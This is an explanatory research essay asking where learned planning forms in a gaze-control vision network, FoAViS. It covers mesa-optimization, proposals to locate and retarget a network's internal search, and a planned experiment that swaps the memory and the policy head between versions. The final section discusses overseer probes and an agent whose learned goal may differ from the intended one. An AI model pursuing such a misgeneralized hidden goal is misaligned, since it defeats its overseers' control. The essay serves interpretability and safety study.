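Even if a system correctly chose where to look first on new layouts, an engineer who wanted to monitor its plans, or stop it from making them, would still need to know where they form. In FoAViS, the policy head chooses the fixations, so it seems the natural place to search, but it may only output a choice that other parts have already made. Some researchers also doubt that learned planning would be located in any one part.

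### A search that engineers could find and redirect

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a proposal for controlling advanced AI systems, assumes that a capable network contains a findable search process that takes a goal as input and returns a plan. Engineers could locate that process and the network's own concept of what its designers want, then connect that concept to the goal input. The network would apply its existing planning skill to the new goal. This works only if the search is separate enough from the rest of the network for engineers to change its goal.

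The same author, johnswentworth, defended the assumption in a later post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). The post points out that people solve very different problems with what looks like one method. Someone planning a trip to the shops starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, and settles the rest afterwards, rather than listing complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. The post argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one method that serves many goals is more compact than a separate response to each. In a fixation policy, such a routine would take a goal such as "find the key" or "find the cup" and return a sequence of looks.

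### Heuristics spread through the network

In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expect something much messier, at least in transformers and convolutional networks. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She has no time to work through a tree of possible moves, so she relies on heuristics developed over years of slower analysis. Her choice resembles the result of a search, and her thinking may include fragments of one, but she runs no separate search procedure.

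*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues mainly that standard search would be an inefficient use of space in a feed-forward network. A standard search algorithm repeats the same few operations many times, but a feed-forward network runs each layer once, so it would need a copy of those operations in every layer. A network with 15 layers could then take about 15 steps of search, which would probably be less useful than 15 layers of good heuristics. Networks can also pack many computations into the same activations, which favours doing several things at once over doing them in sequence. The paper therefore predicts that the ability to optimize will grow gradually, without a clear point at which a network starts optimizing.

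One reader objected that a network able to do so much at once could fit a copy of the search in every layer, especially if the search helped with many tasks. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a different reason to expect heuristics. Developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it is usually more efficient to do the optimizing during training. The paper lists Go, chess and shogi as games where this approach fails.

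Hobbhahn and Peigné say that more recurrence would force them to rethink their argument, and the Sokoban network is recurrent. Even so, its plan is spread over 59 channels in three layers rather than held in a module. Researchers could still read and edit it, so a plan can be both spread out and findable, which neither side's account quite describes. Leela, which isn't recurrent, fits the messy account better. Its lookahead depends on heads in several layers, although one matters far more than the others.

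Attempts to find goals inside smaller networks have had mixed results. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that raising a single channel's activation at one place in a maze often drew the agent there. A single channel can evidently hold goal information, but the agent would respond the same way whether it used that information in a search or was simply attracted to the marked place. *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* describes a failed attempt to locate goal-directed reasoning, which found only reflexes tied to particular goals. The researcher behind *Searching for Searching for Search* now thinks the whole project may be too conceptually confused to be worth pursuing.

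FoAViS is probably closer to Leela than to the Sokoban network. It reuses the same memory weights at every glimpse, but the memory gets only one update before each choice, so a repeated search would have little time to run.

### What each loss can teach

A part of the system learns only from the training signals that reach it, which limits where a plan could form. Hassler and colleagues train FoAViS with two losses at once.

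The task loss is the average error of the system's four answers. Its signal runs backwards through the task head, the memory and the encoder, and from later glimpses to earlier ones, so an error in the fourth answer can change how the network stores the first glimpse. The policy loss makes well-rewarded looks more probable. It trains only the policy head, because the researchers stopped its signal from travelling further back by adding a stop-gradient, an operation that passes numbers forward unchanged but lets no training signal back through.

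For one image, the signal that would reach the memory after the first glimpse without the stop-gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial H_1}=\frac14\sum_{t=1}^{4}\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial H_1}\;-\;\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{3}\tilde R_t\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(f_{t+1}\mid H_t)}{\partial H_1}.$$

The first sum comes from the task loss and the second from the policy loss. $\tilde R_t$ is the rescaled credit for the look chosen at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the policy loss. The stop-gradient removes the second sum.

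Trained on the task loss alone, the memory can learn to prepare for later answers, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. It might also adapt to the policy's usual moves. If the policy usually moves from the centre to a ring around it, the memory could learn to keep details that the ring won't show. But the task loss takes each fixation as given, so it doesn't train the memory to steer the gaze.

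The policy head can use only what the memory holds. With a discount factor of zero, it learns to rank places by immediate gain. With a factor near 1, it could learn a habit of choosing places that help later, but only from features that the memory had stored for the task. It also can do little to compare places that are far apart, because its three layers of 3 × 3 convolutions cover a patch of 7 × 7 cells, so each score depends on 49 of the memory's 4,096 cells.

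If the policy loss trains the memory, its terms for $t=2$ and $t=3$ can change what the memory stores after the first glimpse so that later choices improve. For example, a system might learn to remember a legend that matches colours to corners. This could happen even with a discount factor of zero, because each later look has its own reward. The system would then store information for a later choice without taking that choice into account when making the present one.

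The other possibility arises when the discount factor is above zero, because the credit for the first chosen look, $\tilde R_1$, then includes reward from later looks. Training could favour a memory that represents later looks and uses them to choose the first. Of the combinations described here, this one is the most likely to produce a plan in the memory, though a trained habit could earn the same reward.

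### What happened without the stop-gradient

When Hassler and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, ImageNet accuracy after 75 passes through the training images was 25.5% instead of 61.6%. The overlap score for labelling scenes in ADE20K fell from 24.3 to 18.1. On the digit-among-letters task, accuracy dropped by only half a point.

Two checks indicate that training without the stop-gradient lowered accuracy mostly by damaging the encoder and memory, rather than by making the policy choose worse fixations. Accuracy after the first glimpse fell from 52.1% to 21.4%, even though that glimpse is always at the centre and the policy can't affect it. The researchers also gave each policy's fixations to a frozen network that had trained on random locations. That network scored 66.0% with fixations from the normal policy, 64.9% with those from the policy trained without the stop-gradient, and 63.6%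 with random ones.

The policy's growing certainty seems to be part of the cause. When a policy draws a location that had probability $\pi_f$, it sends back a signal roughly proportional to $1-\pi_f$. This factor is 0.01 for a location with probability 0.99 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. As the policies became nearly certain, most draws sent back almost no signal, with occasional large bursts. In the most extreme batch, the policy's signal in the encoder and memory was 140 times as strong as the task's. On ImageNet, rounding in a low-precision number format made the problem worse. Hassler and colleagues haven't identified exactly how the bursts cause harm.

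Keeping the policy less certain, by setting a target for its entropy, largely solved the problem. ImageNet accuracy was 61.9%, slightly above the stop-gradient version, and ADE20K recovered to 23.8. Fixations from these policies also helped the frozen network more than the normal ones did, by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on ADE20K. Perhaps the memory had learned features useful for choosing where to look, but the differences are small and mostly come from single runs.

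None of these runs gave a look credit for later looks, so neither the collapse nor the recovery is evidence about whether the memory would learn to plan. They do matter for training a far-sighted version, because removing the stop-gradient with no other change could ruin the network before it learned to plan.

Replacing the policy head with one that has only 129 parameters also worked well on ImageNet, with 61.4% accuracy. This head scores each cell from that cell's own memory, so it can't compare cells. If a far-sighted system with such a head coordinated its looks, the coordination would have to come from the encoder or the memory, which would make the plan easier to locate.

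### Exchanging looks between networks

Besides making the random-location network follow a learned policy's fixations, Hassler and colleagues tried the reverse and gave random locations to the network trained with a policy. With four glimpses on ImageNet, the results were:

| Network trained with | Given random locations | Given the learned policy's fixations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random locations | 63.7% | 66.3% |
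| A learned policy | 63.3% | 68.5% |

Replacing random locations with ones chosen by the policy improves the score of the network trained on random locations by 2.6 points and that of the network trained with the policy by 5.2. The second network scores 2.2 points higher than the first on the policy's locations and slightly lower on random ones. It has adapted to the locations its policy chooses, and the policy has learned which locations help it.

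The network's adaptation is fairly specific to the policy it was trained with. When the network trained with an ImageNet policy was given fixations from a policy trained on ADE20K, its accuracy was 65.5%. It was 66.7% with a simple rule that looked wherever the network's features were strongest and avoided recent locations. Both are sensible ways to look around a photograph, but the network wasn't trained with either.

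Hassler and colleagues give two possible reasons why training together helps. The encoder may learn better features because it sees more informative parts of each image, and the memory may learn to combine glimpses of meaningful places. Neither reason requires planned looks. A network trained only on fixations in a fixed triangle would probably also do best with that triangle, even though a fixed pattern involves no choices.

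These transfers also copy the looks but not the mechanism that produced them. The receiving network's policy head plays no part, so the results can't show which part of the system chose where to look.

### Transplanting the memory or the policy head

A more relevant experiment would swap the parts that produce the looks between two versions of a network. A researcher could make both versions from one trained network, using a discount factor of zero for the short-sighted version and a factor near 1 for the far-sighted one. In both, gradients from the policy loss would reach the memory, and an entropy target would keep training stable. The memory and the head would both receive the number of looks left, and both would need connections between distant places.

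The four cells make a suitable test. After an opening glimpse that shows the layout, only the far-sighted system should move its first choice from the middle to an end when it has two looks instead of one. The researcher then pauses both systems before their first choice in a two-look trial and exchanges either their memory states or their policy heads. The first look of each combination depends on what carries the difference:

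| Memory state from | Policy head from | If the memory carries it | If the head carries it | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | Far-sighted | End | End | End |
| Far-sighted | Short-sighted | End | Middle | Middle |
| Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Middle | End | Middle |
| Short-sighted | Short-sighted | Middle | Middle | Middle |

If both mixed systems choose an end, either part is enough by itself. If Hobbhahn and Peigné are right, we would expect the result in the last column most often, because it doesn't trace the plan to any single part.

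A mixed system could also choose the middle because its parts are incompatible. Two networks can store the same information in different patterns of activation, and a head trained on one pattern may misread another. Training both systems from the same starting network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As a control, the researcher could exchange parts between two far-sighted systems trained separately from the same starting point. If the mixtures no longer choose an end, the activation patterns differ too much for the test to work. The researcher should also check that each mixed system still chooses the middle when it has one look.

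Copying the memory state between two runs of a single far-sighted system avoids the mismatch. The researcher would run the system on the same scene, once with one look and once with two, and copy the memory state from the second run into the first. The head would still receive the signal for one look. If the system now chose an end, the memory state would be causing the difference between the runs. If it still chose the middle, the head's own input would be determining the choice.

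Hassler and colleagues' comparison of reward rules comes closest to this design, because only the policy heads differed. They compared accuracy but didn't report whether the first looks differed.

Even a clean result would show only which part of the system causes the first look to differ, and that difference might still come from habit rather than a plan. To tell the two apart, the researcher would still need to try new layouts and run the test that suppresses a later look.

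### What an overseer could conclude

Knowing which part holds the plan would help someone responsible for a system's safety decide where to attach a probe and which part to retrain. If the head carried the far-sightedness, replacing it with a short-sighted head should remove the behaviour, but if the memory carried it, a new head might learn it again.

Even if one component does not look ahead, other parts of the system might. In a robot, a language model might plan a series of things to inspect and pass them one by one to a camera controller that never looks ahead. A test of the controller would find no planning, even though the robot as a whole was planning where to look. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network, but even a whole network may be too small a unit to consider when several work together.

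A plan would also not reveal its purpose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might be pursuing doors or anything red, and its planned route in those mazes would be the same either way. The discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raises the related problem that if a search process is a subroutine, another part of the system decides which problems to give it. An overseer who decoded a plan to look in a drawer would know where the camera was going next, but not why the system was checking the drawer.

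The length of the plan also matters. Hobbhahn and Peigné think long-term planning is the aspect of learned optimization that most raises the risk of a catastrophe, and a plan for the next three fixations is very short. In a post about the chess results of Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, one of the researchers called the results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. The same would probably be true of a similar discovery in a fixation policy, unless the system used the same machinery to plan actions with larger consequences than moving a camera.
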